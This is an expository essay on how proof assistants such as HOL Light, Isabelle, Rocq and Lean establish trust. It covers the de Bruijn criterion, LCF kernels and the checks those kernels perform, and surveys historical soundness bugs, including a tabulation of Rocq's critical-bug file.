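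Rerunning an old script after a repair can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, because the tactics may have changed since the user wrote it. Stored proofs have a similar problem, since Rocq and Lean change the format of their compiled files from time to time. A plain, documented text like Automath's stays usable longer.

The size of a proof depends heavily on how its author writes it down. Suppose each lemma in a chain of thirty uses the one before it twice. Naming the lemmas keeps the proof to thirty short entries, but replacing every name with the proof it stands for makes the first lemma's proof appear 2²⁹ times, or more than 500 million. Automath avoided this repetition by naming nearly everything.

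Pollack describes another trade-off between size and time. A proof expression in the calculus of constructions is essentially a derivation with some steps left out, including those that justify unfolding and computing. This makes the file smaller, but each checker must work out the missing steps, which in bad cases takes impossibly long. An author can instead add notes on how the original system got from one expression to the other. The next checker then only has to follow them, but the notes may become very large. Sometimes a different proof avoids the long computation. Pollack's example is the equation ack(100) − ack(100) = 0, where ack is a function that grows so fast that no computer could work out ack(100). Proving the equation by calculation is therefore hopeless, but a proof that first shows n − n = 0 for every n takes a line or two.

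A system can satisfy the de Bruijn criterion and also have an LCF kernel, since the criterion concerns what the system outputs and the LCF architecture concerns how it protects theorems internally. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) presents LCF's abstract type and Coq's stored proofs as two ways to limit what people need to examine to a small part of a large system.

Automath relied only on stored proofs. Metamath is similar, and a checker for it needs little more than the ability to substitute expressions for variables. Rocq and Lean satisfy the criterion because their tactics must build an expression for the kernel to check, and separate checkers exist for both. By default, HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle have only an LCF kernel. Isabelle can record proof terms if the user asks for them, and the patch to HOL Light's kernel described above records proofs that a program could then export.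 With recording switched on, these systems have both an LCF kernel and proofs that another program can recheck. Pollack suggests combining the two differently, by writing the small rechecking program itself in LCF style so that its soundness depends on very few lines.

PVS and ACL2 have neither a small trusted kernel nor proofs that a small separate program can recheck, so their users trust the whole prover. J Moore, who helped to write ACL2's predecessor NQTHM, once said that for years a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs NQTHM had checked than its code, because the code was longer.

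### Whether stored proofs are necessary

Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) quotes the Edinburgh LCF manual on the abstract type: "This security releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs".

Paulson still takes that view and would rather spend the memory on uses such as running six automatic provers alongside Isabelle and loading very large libraries. He also complains that supporters of the de Bruijn criterion behave as if discarding proofs were a moral failing, while Coq users work hard to keep their stored proofs small. The most extreme doubts are about deliberate deception, such as a contractor tampering with how a system displays formulas. He considers it paranoid to design proof assistants against that sort of threat.

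Paulson's main objection applies to LCF as much as to de Bruijn's approach. Both ignore the script that a person wrote, and neither gives a mathematician who distrusts computers any reason to believe the theorem. An abstract type means nothing to such a reader, and a separate checker is "still a great heap of computer code". Paulson's third approach is to make the script readable, with its structure visible and the intermediate claims written out, so that people can follow and judge the argument without the machine. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, names two languages designed for this: Isar, part of Isabelle, and the language of Mizar, a Polish proof assistant from the 1970s. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps stop following the expected line of reasoning. He wants readable proofs in addition to a kernel.

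Those who want rechecking reply that many proofs have no readable version. In a mailing-list discussion that included the Isabelle developer Makarius (2016), Mark Adams pointed to the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture. Parts of it prove large numbers of inequalities by highly automated steps, and a readable script would show only that somebody called the automation. In the same discussion, Pollack granted that truly independent checking is demanding for a reader, but he thought it still added confidence. He listed the separate checkers that Coq and some HOL systems already had.

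De Bruijn would have agreed with parts of both positions, since he wanted proofs to be kept and people to be able to read them. He imagined a future system that fills a gap in an argument and then either shows its proof in the user's language or reports that it has thrown the proof away as unreadable. He called systems that discard the proof "black box systems" and found them "slightly against the ethical principles of justification".

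I expect legibility to become a weaker safeguard as programs write more of the proofs, because a person can read a script of a few hundred lines but not one of millions. Deception has also become a more realistic worry since Paulson wrote in 2022. A malicious metaprogram could exploit the Lean bug of July 2026, and a separate checker has a chance of catching a proof that depends on such a bug.

### Pollack on believing a machine-checked proof

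Pollack's paper, which also appeared as a book chapter in 1998, makes the fullest case for rechecking. Pollack asks how computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem could give you a reason to believe the theorem. He holds that belief needs some personal experience of understanding, and the proof is far too long for you to understand by reading.

He answers by splitting the problem in two. A machine can settle the formal question of whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, but only a reader can settle the informal question of whether the formula at the end means what people call Fermat's last theorem.

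To answer the formal question, you read a simple checker that does no searching, uses no heuristics and is shorter than almost any serious formal proof. Once you understand why it accepts only valid derivations, you have a reason to believe whatever it accepts. Your belief still depends on your own understanding, but of a method for checking proofs rather than of a single proof.

Pollack was answering a well-known 1979 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, as colleagues read, use and discuss the proof, and that a machine-checked proof can't earn trust this way, so people must take it on faith or not at all. Pollack accepted their description of mathematics but rejected the conclusion. Colleagues and referees can write their own checkers, run them on the same files and compare results, and a checker gains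 credibility as more people use and examine it.

Rechecking a proof differs from having several people repeat a large computation. De Bruijn gives the example of a computer search that finds exactly 24,103 solutions to some combinatorial problem. He argues that the output is not a proof, even if every program involved is correct. At most, there is a proof that the number is right if the program prints it when run on an ideal machine. But the search program can often be adapted to write out a formal proof as it runs, and anyone can then check the proof or inspect any part of it. Pollack makes a similar point about the four-colour theorem in *More on conclusiveness of proofs*. Each new program to test its cases has to deal with all the technicalities of the problem, whereas a checker for a formal system should be very simple.

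Sharing proofs between checkers has turned out to be harder than this suggests, because the checkers must implement the same logic. Pollack admits that the phrase "in the same logic" makes experts "roll on the floor with laughter". He also rejects the shortcut of having a proof tool cryptographically sign each theorem it has checked. A second system that accepts the signature is trusting the first tool without checking a proof itself.

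The checker still runs on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that nobody can read in full. Pollack's practical remedy is to run it on several different platforms. He thinks it unlikely that a platform fault would make a checker accept a bad proof, and incredible that unrelated platforms would make the same error. Proving the whole platform correct would not satisfy him as a philosopher, because that proof would itself be too long to read and would need a trusted checker. It would also cover only a model of the processor, and only physics and experiment connect that model to the actual chip. He concludes that belief in machine-checked mathematics depends on empirical knowledge in a way that belief in an ordinary proof does not. Readers of ordinary proofs depend on their brains working properly, but Pollack observes that nobody expects them to have a theory of the brain before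 they believe what they have understood.

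## What the kernels of HOL, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have to check

A trusted checker is only reassuring if somebody can read it, and some kernels are much easier to read than others. HOL Light's kernel is a single file, which a Hacker News commenter put at about 500 lines in 2026. A kernel for a weaker logic can be smaller still. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* builds a teaching checker for arithmetic in 234 lines.

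Larger kernels are harder to measure. In 2015 Makarius read the source code of several systems and compared them. He rated HOL Light's kernel very small, HOL4's somewhat larger, and Isabelle's and Coq's much larger than both. He remarked that it isn't immediately clear which of Isabelle's modules belong to its kernel, so a line count depends on which modules are included.

| Kernel | Written in | Size | Year |
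|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | OCaml | About 500 lines; 671 with comments in Debian's copy | 2026; 2012 |
| Isabelle | Standard ML | No settled count; "quite substantial" in Makarius's view | 2015 |
| Rocq | OCaml | No settled count; Makarius guessed slightly more than Isabelle | 2015 |
| Lean 4 | C++ | No settled count; a whole directory of source files | 2026 |
| nanoda, an independent checker for Lean | Rust | No settled count; covers the same logic as Lean's kernel | 2026 |
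| Naskrecki's teaching kernel | Python | 234 lines | 2026 |

Most of the difference between the kernels comes from their logics. The kernels of Rocq and Lean run programs and check definitions of data types, while HOL leaves both to code outside its kernel.

### Side conditions and definitions in HOL and Isabelle

Even a 500-line kernel contains conditions that a programmer could easily forget. HOL Light's rule ABS turns s = t into (λx. s) = (λx. t), provided no assumption mentions x as a free variable. Without that proviso, anybody could do this:

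1. x = 0 ⊢ x = 0 (by ASSUME)
2. x = 0 ⊢ (λx. x) = (λx. 0) (by the faulty ABS)
3. x = 0 ⊢ 1 = 0 (apply both functions to 1)
4. 0 = 0 ⊢ 1 = 0 (put 0 for x)

HOL's kernel also has to check definitions, and it rejects any that contain a type variable missing from the constant's own type. Suppose a user defines a constant c as "any two members of α are equal", where α stands for any type. Since c is a truth value, its type doesn't mention α, yet c would be true if α had one member and false if α were the natural numbers. Makarius counts the historic confusion over this point as evidence that HOL is less simple than the type theory it grew from.

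Isabelle's kernel also has to handle unification and work out which types belong to which type classes (groups of types that share operations). Isabelle lets users define one constant differently for different types, so the system or the user has to check that the definitions aren't circular. In 2015 the system checked this for constants but left it to users for new types, and one user exploited that gap to prove False.

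### Definitional equality

HOL Light's kernel does almost no computing. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, a program outside the kernel applies the definition of addition several times, and the kernel creates a theorem at each step. In Lean the whole proof is one word:

```
example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The term `rfl` proves any statement of the form a = a. The kernel accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because unfolding the definition of addition and computing both sides gives the same result. If a bug made the kernel treat 2 + 2 and 5 as the same, it would also accept `rfl` as a proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

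The kernels of Rocq and Lean may have to calculate during any type check, because types in these systems can contain values. Suppose `Vec n` is the type of lists with n entries. Joining two lists of two entries gives something of type `Vec (2 + 2)`, and a function that expects a `Vec 4` should accept it. The logic therefore has a conversion rule: if e has type α, and α is definitionally equal to β, then e also has type β.

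Lean's definitional equality also includes proof irrelevance, which makes any two proofs of the same proposition equal. For example, two copies of the number 5, each packaged with a proof that 5 < 10, are equal even if the proofs differ (Broekhoff 2025, *Don't trust, verify*). The kernel must apply this rule only to proofs. If it applied the rule to ordinary data, 0 and 1 would be equal, since both are natural numbers.

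No program can decide Lean's definitional equality in every case. Broekhoff explains the argument, which comes from Mario Carneiro, the developer of *Lean4Lean*:

1. Take any computer program M. Let f count upwards from 0 and return a fixed value once it reaches a number of steps that M does not complete.
2. Lean would normally reject f, because f may never stop. It accepts f if f takes an extra argument: a proof that nobody can count upwards for ever.
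3. That claim is false, so no such proof exists, but a theorem may assume it as a hypothesis.
4. Under the hypothesis, f(0) is definitionally equal to the fixed value exactly when M halts. Turing showed that no program can decide whether M halts for every M.

Lean's kernel therefore uses an algorithm that finds only some of the equalities. It may accept that α equals β and that β equals γ, and still reject the claim that α equals γ. This is safer than accepting false equalities, which could make the kernel accept a bad proof, but it means the kernel rejects some good ones. For example, a proof can stop checking after a harmless simplification.

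### Inductive types

Paulson recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that adding inductive definitions to the calculus of constructions produced, in essence, the logic of Rocq and Lean. An inductive type is a data type that its author defines by listing how to build its members. The natural numbers have two constructors:

```
inductive Nat
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The kernel uses this to generate a recursor, the principle for reasoning about the type. For `Nat`, the recursor is ordinary induction, which gives P(n) for every n from a proof of P(0) and a proof that P(n) implies P(n + 1). *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, lists generating the recursor among a Lean kernel's tasks, along with checking that the constructors fit the type's specification.

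A mistake in the generating code could make the logic inconsistent. If the code left out the zero case, for example, a user could let P(n) be False for every n. The remaining case would require a proof that False implies False, which is trivial, and the recursor would then yield a proof of False.

The kernel does not check that a type has any members. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), a guide for security evaluations from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute INRIA, gives the example of a binary tree type whose only constructor needs two smaller trees. Nobody can build the first tree, so the type is empty. Every statement that begins "for all trees" is then true but worthless, even though the logic remains consistent.

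### The positivity check

Some inductive definitions are contradictory in themselves:

```
inductive Bad
  | mk (f : Bad → False) : Bad
```

A member of `Bad` is a wrapper around a function that turns any member of `Bad` into a proof of False. If the kernel accepted the definition, a proof of False would follow:

1. Define a function g from `Bad` to False by g(mk f) = f(mk f). It unwraps its argument and applies the function inside to the argument itself.
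2. Since g has type `Bad → False`, `mk g` is a member of `Bad`.
3. g(mk g) is a proof of False.

The positivity check stops this by rejecting any definition in which the new type appears to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument, as `Bad` does in `Bad → False`. A check for endless recursion would not stop it, because g never calls itself. A constructor may still take a function from `Nat` to the new type, which describes a tree with infinitely many branches at each node.

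The check becomes harder when the new type sits inside another one, which makes it a nested inductive type:

```
inductive Tree
  | node (children : List Tree) : Tree
```

`Tree` is harmless because a list only stores its entries. If `List` were instead a wrapper around functions from its parameter to False, `Tree` would have the same problem as `Bad`, so the kernel has to check how the outer type uses its parameter. Lean's kernel does this by generating an auxiliary type for "list of trees" and checking the two types together. One of the soundness bugs of 2026 was in this translation. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, as quoted on Tildes, the translation dropped certain parameters from the auxiliary type, so the kernel did not type check them.

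### Universe levels

In type theory a type is itself an expression, so it needs a type of its own. The simplest choice would be a single type of all types, `Type`, which would also be a member of itself. An inductive type shows why this is contradictory:

```
inductive Coll
  | mk (A : Type) (f : A → Coll) : Coll
```

A `Coll` is a collection of other collections, with the members of some type A as labels. Say that s is a member of `mk A f` if f(a) = s for some a in A. If `Type` contains every type, A can be a type made out of collections:

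1. Let A be the type of all collections that are not members of themselves, and let f return each of them unchanged.
2. Let R be `mk A f`. Then s is a member of R exactly when s is not a member of s.
3. Put R for s. R is a member of R exactly when it is not.

This is Russell's paradox again. Rocq and Lean block it with an endless series of universes. `Type 0` contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, `Type 1` contains `Type 0`, and so on. If a constructor stores a type from `Type 0`, the new inductive type goes in `Type 1`. So `Coll` belongs to `Type 1`, as does the type A of step 1, which makes A too big for `mk`. Rocq's `-type-in-type` option removes the levels, and ANSSI forbids it in evaluated projects.

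The check adds code to a kernel because users rarely write levels as numbers. They use variables instead, so the kernel has to compare formulas such as max(u, v + 1). *Lean4Lean* treats two formulas as equal if they agree for every value of the variables. Propositions need an exception, because "for every proposition P, P implies P" should itself be a proposition, although it ranges over all of them. Lean handles this with an operation imax(a, b), which is 0 when b is 0 and max(a, b) otherwise. An error in this arithmetic that placed a large type one level too low could bring back the paradox.

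HOL has no type of types, so its kernel needs none of this.

### The guard check on recursive functions

Since a proof is a function in these systems, a function that calls itself for ever could prove anything:

```
def loop (n : Nat) : False := loop n
```

The types match, so `loop 0` would be a proof of False. Rocq's kernel prevents this kind of circular reasoning with a guard check, which requires every recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the original argument. For example, a function called on n + 1 may call itself on n.

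The guard check has to reject some functions that terminate or might terminate. One example is the function that counts the steps of the Collatz procedure, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that the procedure always reaches 1, and 3n + 1 is larger than n, so the guard check rejects the obvious definition.

Lean moves this check out of the kernel. Its kernel supports only recursors, and code outside the kernel translates recursive definitions into terms that use them. If the translation goes wrong, the kernel usually rejects the result.

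HOL's kernel rejects any definition c = t in which t mentions c. If it accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtracting f(n) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Users of HOL and Isabelle can still write recursive functions, but a program outside the kernel first has to prove that a function satisfying the equations exists. *Papers on (Co)Induction and (Co)Recursion*, Paulson's University of Cambridge page, describes deriving recursion from basic logical principles as "surprisingly difficult".

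Since version 8.11, Rocq has let users switch off the guard, positivity and universe checks for individual definitions. Rocq reports definitions made this way as axioms, and ANSSI forbids them.

### Modules

Rocq lets users group definitions into modules and prove theorems about any module that meets a given description. In ANSSI's example, the description of an access-control system requires an operation that merges two permissions, and the merged permission must allow an action exactly when at least one of the originals did. A developer proves theorems from the description alone and later supplies an actual system.

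The kernel has to check that the actual system meets the description. ANSSI's simplest model uses natural numbers for permissions and actions. Permission c allows action a when c ≥ a, and merging two permissions takes the larger, which meets the description. Suppose the kernel skipped the check and somebody supplied a system in which merging takes the smaller. Permission 5 allows action 3, so by the description the merger of 5 and 1 also allows it. But that merger is 1, so the kernel would accept a proof of 1 ≥ 3, which is false.

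Lean's kernel has no modules of this kind. Its users describe such systems with ordinary data types, which the kernel checks like any others.

### Built-in arithmetic

With the definition of `Nat` above, the number one million is `succ` applied a million times to `zero`, so squaring it by unfolding definitions would be impractical. Lean 4's kernel therefore stores numbers in binary and calls fast code for operations on them. ammkrn describes this extension as optional, because a checker without it can still be correct, but will be too slow for many proofs.

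The kernel now has two ways to compute the same operation, and they must agree on every input. By Lean's definition, 5 / 0 = 0. If the fast code returned 1, a user could prove 5 / 0 = 1 by the fast route and 5 / 0 = 0 from the definition, and so 0 = 1. The arithmetic code also becomes part of the trusted computing base, often along with a large third-party library. LCF-style kernels don't calculate with the numbers in a proof, so they can do without large integers. For these kernels, Makarius and Harrison agreed that 64-bit integers with an explicit overflow check would be more robust than arbitrarily large ones.

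### Short proofs and large kernels

The main benefit of computing in the kernel is that proofs can be short. Suppose a user writes a function `isPrime` that tries every possible divisor, and proves once that if it returns `true`, the number is prime. After that, a proof that 1009 is prime takes one line:

```
theorem p : Prime 1009 := isPrime_sound 1009 rfl
```

To check `rfl`, the kernel runs `isPrime 1009` and compares the result with `true`. The proof would be just as short for a twenty-digit number, though the kernel might take far too long to check it. This technique is called proof by reflection, and Georges Gonthier used it in his machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the kernel then acts as an unverified rewriting engine. A HOL program can do the same divisions, but the kernel has to check each step, and a stored proof would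 contain all the steps.

The trade-off is milder in simpler logics. In HOL Light, "and" is not primitive, so each use of a rule for "and" takes several kernel steps. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) examines how adding symbols and rules to a kernel shortens proofs and how it affects proof checking.

Some automation can stay outside the kernel. Lean (2026) describes cooperating solvers that produce ordinary proof terms, including solvers for linear integer arithmetic and commutative rings.

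A kernel can keep growing as developers add features. ANSSI lists cumulative inductive types in Coq 8.7, mutually recursive records in 8.9, and a new universe of propositions and primitive types in 8.10, with a release every six months. Lean's developers chose a simpler kernel at first, partly because soundness bugs kept turning up in Coq. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel with fast arithmetic, nested inductive types and direct access to record fields, mostly for performance, and these extensions introduced soundness bugs.

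Carneiro proved Lean 3's logic consistent, assuming that a modest strengthening of ZFC set theory is consistent, but that proof no longer applies directly to Lean 4. *Lean4Lean* also acknowledges that its formal account of Lean does not yet specify exactly which equations a valid inductive definition adds, and calls this the largest remaining piece of theory.

### Paulson's argument and the replies

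Paulson criticized large kernels in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Machine Logic. It opens with a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda had accepted it. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he writes that only the systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". He argues that HOL and Isabelle provide recursive functions and data types outside the kernel, which takes hard work from the people who write the packages. A bug in such a package makes a proof fail, whereas a bug in the corresponding Lean code can produce a proof of False.

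Defenders of dependent types reply that they want to keep proofs, which would be enormous if they spelled out every calculation. Many also want to be able to run the functions they define. A HOL package may prove only that a suitable function exists, and one Hacker News commenter doubted that anybody could evaluate a function defined that way on a concrete argument. Another answered that Isabelle also exports programs, and needs no proof objects to do it.

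Ten years earlier Bauer, a constructive mathematician who has designed a proof assistant, argued in Mathematics and Computation that computation is a fundamental activity and needs no justification in terms of deduction steps. Every logic already relies on some computation, because applying a rule means substituting expressions for variables, and substitution is close to a programming language. But in an earlier post he limited his relaxed attitude toward proof checking to mathematics, where people cooperate and so deal easily with mistakes and even dishonesty. He thought that an adversarial setting, such as a machine that runs a stranger's code because it comes with a proof, had different requirements.

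Bauer's principle justifies some computation in a kernel, but it doesn't determine how much. Substitution takes a few dozen lines of code, while Lean's support for nested inductive types is far more complicated and contained a bug that led to a proof of False. Paulson's design avoids that risk, but its proofs are very long if the system stores them. An intermediate design would keep the basic kernel simple and admit a faster procedure only after somebody has proved it correct in the system itself, as one of the Hacker News commenters proposed. Any change to the logic of an existing system would be disruptive. Carneiro mentions that his work might one day lead him to recommend better typing rules for Lean, but he hasn't done so yet because of the disruption to current users.

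## Soundness bugs: the kinds people found up to 2025

Versions of Isabelle, Rocq and Lean have all accepted proofs of False. The fault can lie in any of four places:

- The logic. Its rules contradict each other, or contradict an axiom that users expect to be able to add, so even a perfect implementation would accept a proof of False.
- The check on definitions. The rules of reasoning are fine, but the system admits a definition that contradicts itself.
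- The kernel's code. The design is right, and the program departs from it.
- The host language or the runtime. The kernel's source code is right, but something beneath it lets a program bypass the kernel or corrupt its memory.

Russell's paradox was a fault in Frege's logic. Rocq, then called Coq, had a milder fault of this kind in 2002, when its library of real numbers gained axioms that contradicted a feature called impredicative Set. This feature let users define a data type by quantifying over all data types, including the one being defined. The logic and the axioms may each have been consistent on their own. The developers dropped the feature in October 2004.

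### A definition that contradicts itself in Isabelle

Overloading in Isabelle, which gives one constant different meanings at different types, lets a user declare the constant first and supply those meanings later, even after other definitions have used it. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, show how to prove False with this freedom:

1. Declare a constant c that can have any type, and leave it undefined. From here on, c means its version among the truth values.
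2. Define a type T whose members are True and c. Isabelle demands a proof that T is not empty, which is easy because True is a member.
3. Define c as the statement "the members of T are not all equal".

If c is true, then T contains only True, so its members are all equal, and step 3 makes c false. If c is false, then T contains both True and False, so its members are not all equal, and step 3 makes c true. So c is true exactly when it is false, and False follows.

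The type T and the constant c depend on each other. Isabelle's kernel checked for circular definitions, but it tracked only dependencies between constants, so it did not detect cycles that passed through a type.

People had tried to close this gap for years. In 1997 Makarius Wenzel, the Isabelle developer, showed that overloading was safe in a simplified setting, where the user supplies all the meanings of a constant at once and defines no types in between. Isabelle itself was less strict, and Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 hardly checked overloaded definitions. A user could define c on the one-entry list [x] as the negation of c on the pair ([], x), and c on that pair as c on [x], which makes c([x]) its own negation. Wenzel added a proper check to the kernel for Isabelle2007, but it still ignored types. Kunčar and Popescu found this remaining hole in 2014, along with a separate mistake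 in the check that led to a contradiction without relying on the gap with types.

The developers could not forbid all types that depend on undefined constants, because some useful types depend on them. For example, a red-black tree is a binary tree, used for fast lookup, whose entries are sorted by ≤, and it should need only one definition for every type with an ordering. In Rocq, the tree type can take the ordering as an argument, so the kernel needs no special support for overloading. HOL's types cannot depend on values, so Isabelle's developers had to extend its logic. Paulson leaves this drawback of the simpler logic out of his case against large kernels.

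Kunčar and Popescu's repair records every constant and type that each definition mentions. It then requires that no two definitions overlap and that every chain of dependencies ends. They proved that definitions meeting these conditions are consistent with higher-order logic. The patch on TU Munich's *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* page was small because the existing dependency code already treated names of constants and types the same way. Building the whole Isabelle distribution and the Archive of Formal Proofs, its users' shared library, took no longer than before. The repair has been part of Isabelle since the 2016 release.

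### Rocq's guard check and propositional extensionality

Propositional extensionality is the principle that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. Many Rocq users assumed they could safely add it as an axiom. It holds in the simplest interpretation of the logic, where a proposition is just a truth value and all true propositions are the same. In December 2013, people discovered that Rocq could disprove the principle.

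*newbie questions about homotopy theory & advantage of UF/Coq*, a mailing-list thread from the following month, contains a complete proof of False from one consequence of the axiom. In simplified notation it looks like this:

```
axiom E : (False → False) = True

def loop (u : True) : False :=
  loop (convert E (fun f => cases f of nothing))
```

It works as follows:

1. "False implies False" has a proof, and so does True. Each therefore implies the other, and propositional extensionality makes them equal. That is E.
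2. The inner function proves "False implies False". It takes a proof f of False and distinguishes the ways of building f. There are none, so there are no cases to write.
3. Since E makes the two propositions equal, `convert E` turns this function into a proof of True.
4. `loop` takes a proof of True and calls itself on the proof from step 3. If the kernel accepts the definition, then `loop` applied to any proof of True is a proof of False.

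The guard check should reject this endless recursion, because the proof from step 3 is not a smaller piece of u. But to handle trees with infinitely many branches, the check counts a function as smaller if everything it returns is smaller. It also counts a case distinction as smaller if every case is. The inner function has no cases and never returns anything, so it passes both tests trivially. The check then still counted the function as smaller after `convert`, as though changing an expression's type could not change its size.

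McBride (2014), in the same thread, gives an example of why this is wrong. The natural numbers can be matched one to one with binary trees whose nodes carry numbers, and the matching can pair 666 with the tree that has a single node labelled 666. If a program may treat a label as the tree paired with it, the label inside this tree is the whole tree again, so a recursion into the "smaller" piece never ends. McBride notes that recursors, the only form of recursion in Lean's kernel, avoid this problem because they fix how the program views the data type throughout the recursion.

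Maxime Dénès, one of the people who found the clash, located the mistake in the guard check's definition of "smaller". He had a patch, but found it harder to keep the check from rejecting legitimate recursive functions too. He found that the trick also worked in Agda, another proof assistant based on dependent types. Roux (2014), another participant, found it very disturbing that Rocq had no model in which propositions are truth values. Two months later, Dénès (2014) discussed a similar paradox for infinite data in *Propositional extensionality*, after somebody had just carried it over to Agda. He thought this paradox showed "more than just an implementation bug".

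Whether this is a soundness bug depends on what counts as Rocq's logic. Without the axiom, nobody derived False, only that "False implies False" and True are different propositions. Rocq's developers describe the problem as an incompatibility discovered late. Yet Rocq's own library of sets had included the extensionality axiom from version 6.1, so anyone who loaded that library was working in an inconsistent theory. Kunčar and Popescu say the problem went undetected for 17 years. The developers tightened the guard check in October 2014.

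### Coding errors in the kernel

Rocq's kernel has three programs for running computations, which its developers call conversion machines: an evaluator written in OCaml, a virtual machine written in C, and a compiler that translates expressions into OCaml and then into native code. All three must give the same results, just as Lean's fast arithmetic must agree with the definitions.

From version 8.1 until spring 2015, Coq's virtual machine confused some constructors of any inductive type with more than 256. The limit suggests that it stored a constructor's number in a single byte, where 256 wraps round to 0. If so, the first constructor and the 257th looked the same, which allowed a three-step proof of False.

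1. Define a function P from the type to propositions, with P(c0) = True and P(x) = False for every other constructor x.
2. Have the virtual machine compare c0 with c256. The comparison succeeds, so the kernel accepts the one-word proof that c0 = c256.
3. P(c0) is True, which has a proof. Since c0 = c256, the same proof proves P(c256), which is False.

The logic and its published rules are not at fault here. A type with 257 constructors is unusual but plausible, since a model of a processor might have one for each instruction. The mistake remained for about eight years.

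Other errors in the fast machines were just as mundane. The native compiler had to translate Rocq's names into names that OCaml allows, and it translated `α` and `__U03b1_` to the same name, which was enough to make it treat True and False as equal. From version 8.5 to 8.16.0, it also compared the wrong parts of function types. To decide whether A → B equals C → D, it should have compared A with C and B with D. On 32-bit computers, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 multiplied large integers incorrectly.

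Other bugs come from mishandling variables. Most of these kernels follow de Bruijn and replace the name of each bound variable with a number, which counts the binders between the variable and the binder that introduced it. For example, λx. λy. x becomes λ. λ. 1, because one binder lies in between. Moving an expression under another binder requires raising some of its numbers by one. If the programmer forgets, a variable silently refers to the wrong binder, much as the faulty version of HOL's ABS rule let a variable escape its assumption. At least four of Rocq's bugs were of this kind. One of them, in the guard check, probably dated from version 5.10 in the 1990s and lasted until December 2008.

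### Faults beneath the kernel

The argument that an LCF kernel is safe assumes that nothing can alter a theorem after the kernel has made it. If the host language lets programs overwrite strings in place, a script could take a harmless theorem about a constant, change the constant's name in memory, and hold a "theorem" about something else. HOL Light's users know of ways to exploit OCaml, such as `Obj.magic`. In *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, a 2018 mailing-list thread, a participant said the popular attitude was that users should take care not to use these exploits. The participant used neither HOL Light nor Isabelle and advised readers to discount the remark for that reason.

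Isabelle had a subtler problem with parallel computation. To save time, it can let later parts of a file use a theorem while another thread is still proving it. If the unfinished proof can access that theorem through a variable both threads share, it can rely on the theorem it is supposed to prove. The induction argument for LCF kernels assumes that each theorem depends only on earlier ones, so it fails here even if every kernel function is correct.

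In *Circular reasoning via multithreading seems too easy*, Makarius (2016) replied to Peter Lammich, an Isabelle user who found it "a bit scary" that his first naive attempt to trick the system this way had worked at once. Another participant, Lars Hupel, counted 48 uses of unprotected shared variables in one directory of Isabelle's source code and 181 in another. Makarius asked what was wrong with them, since such a variable does no harm by itself. But in the wider discussion Makarius also proposed a separate proof checker that would run on an ML implementation unrelated to Isabelle's own.

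Rocq's virtual machine is written in C, which does not stop a program from overwriting its own memory. Version 8.13.0 had a buffer overflow in floating-point operations that could in principle let a proof file run arbitrary code inside the proof assistant. That code could make the kernel accept proofs that break the rules of the logic. Triggering the bug by accident usually crashed the program, so it was easy to notice.

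### Rocq's file of critical bugs

Coq's developers keep a public file of the critical bugs found since version 8.0. For most of them, it gives the affected releases, who found the bug and the estimated risk. The edition for version 8.20 lists 49 bugs as fixed and six as open. The file also records whether each bug affected coqchk, a separate program from the same developers that rechecks compiled proof files without the virtual machine or the native compiler.

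| Part of the system | Fixed bugs | coqchk unaffected | coqchk affected | Unclear or not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion machines | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Universe levels | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Typing rules, including recursion | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Clashes with axioms in the libraries | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Modules | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Direct access to record fields | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
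| Total | 49 | 23 | 9 | 17 |

The conversion machines account for almost two fifths of the bugs, which supports the worry about putting fast computation into a kernel. Rechecking with coqchk helps most with these bugs, since it leaves out the fast machines. It helps much less with universe levels, where coqchk shared at least three of the seven faults. A few entries are not errors in the kernel proper, such as one about a command that failed to report unsafe settings.

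The bugs lasted for anything from a single release to well over a decade:

| Bug | Affected releases | coqchk | Developers' estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing adjustment of variable numbers in the guard check | Probably 5.10 to 8.1pl4 | Not recorded | Improbable by chance |
| Missing constraints on universe levels of type parameters | 8.4 to 8.9.1, in theory from 8.1 | Affected | Moderate |
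| More than 256 constructors | 8.1 to 8.4pl5 | Unaffected | None given |
| Tactic could alter a stored value inside the virtual machine | 8.1 to 8.16.1 | Unaffected | Seems to need an unusual tactic |
| Wrong parts of function types compared | 8.5 to 8.16.0 | Unaffected | Systematic |
| Altered arrays not restored before a comparison | 8.13 to 8.16.0 | Affected | Some, for users of built-in arrays |
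| Wrong multiplication on 32-bit computers | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | Unaffected | Critical |
| Buffer overflow in floating-point operations | 8.13.0 | Unaffected | High for users of these operations |

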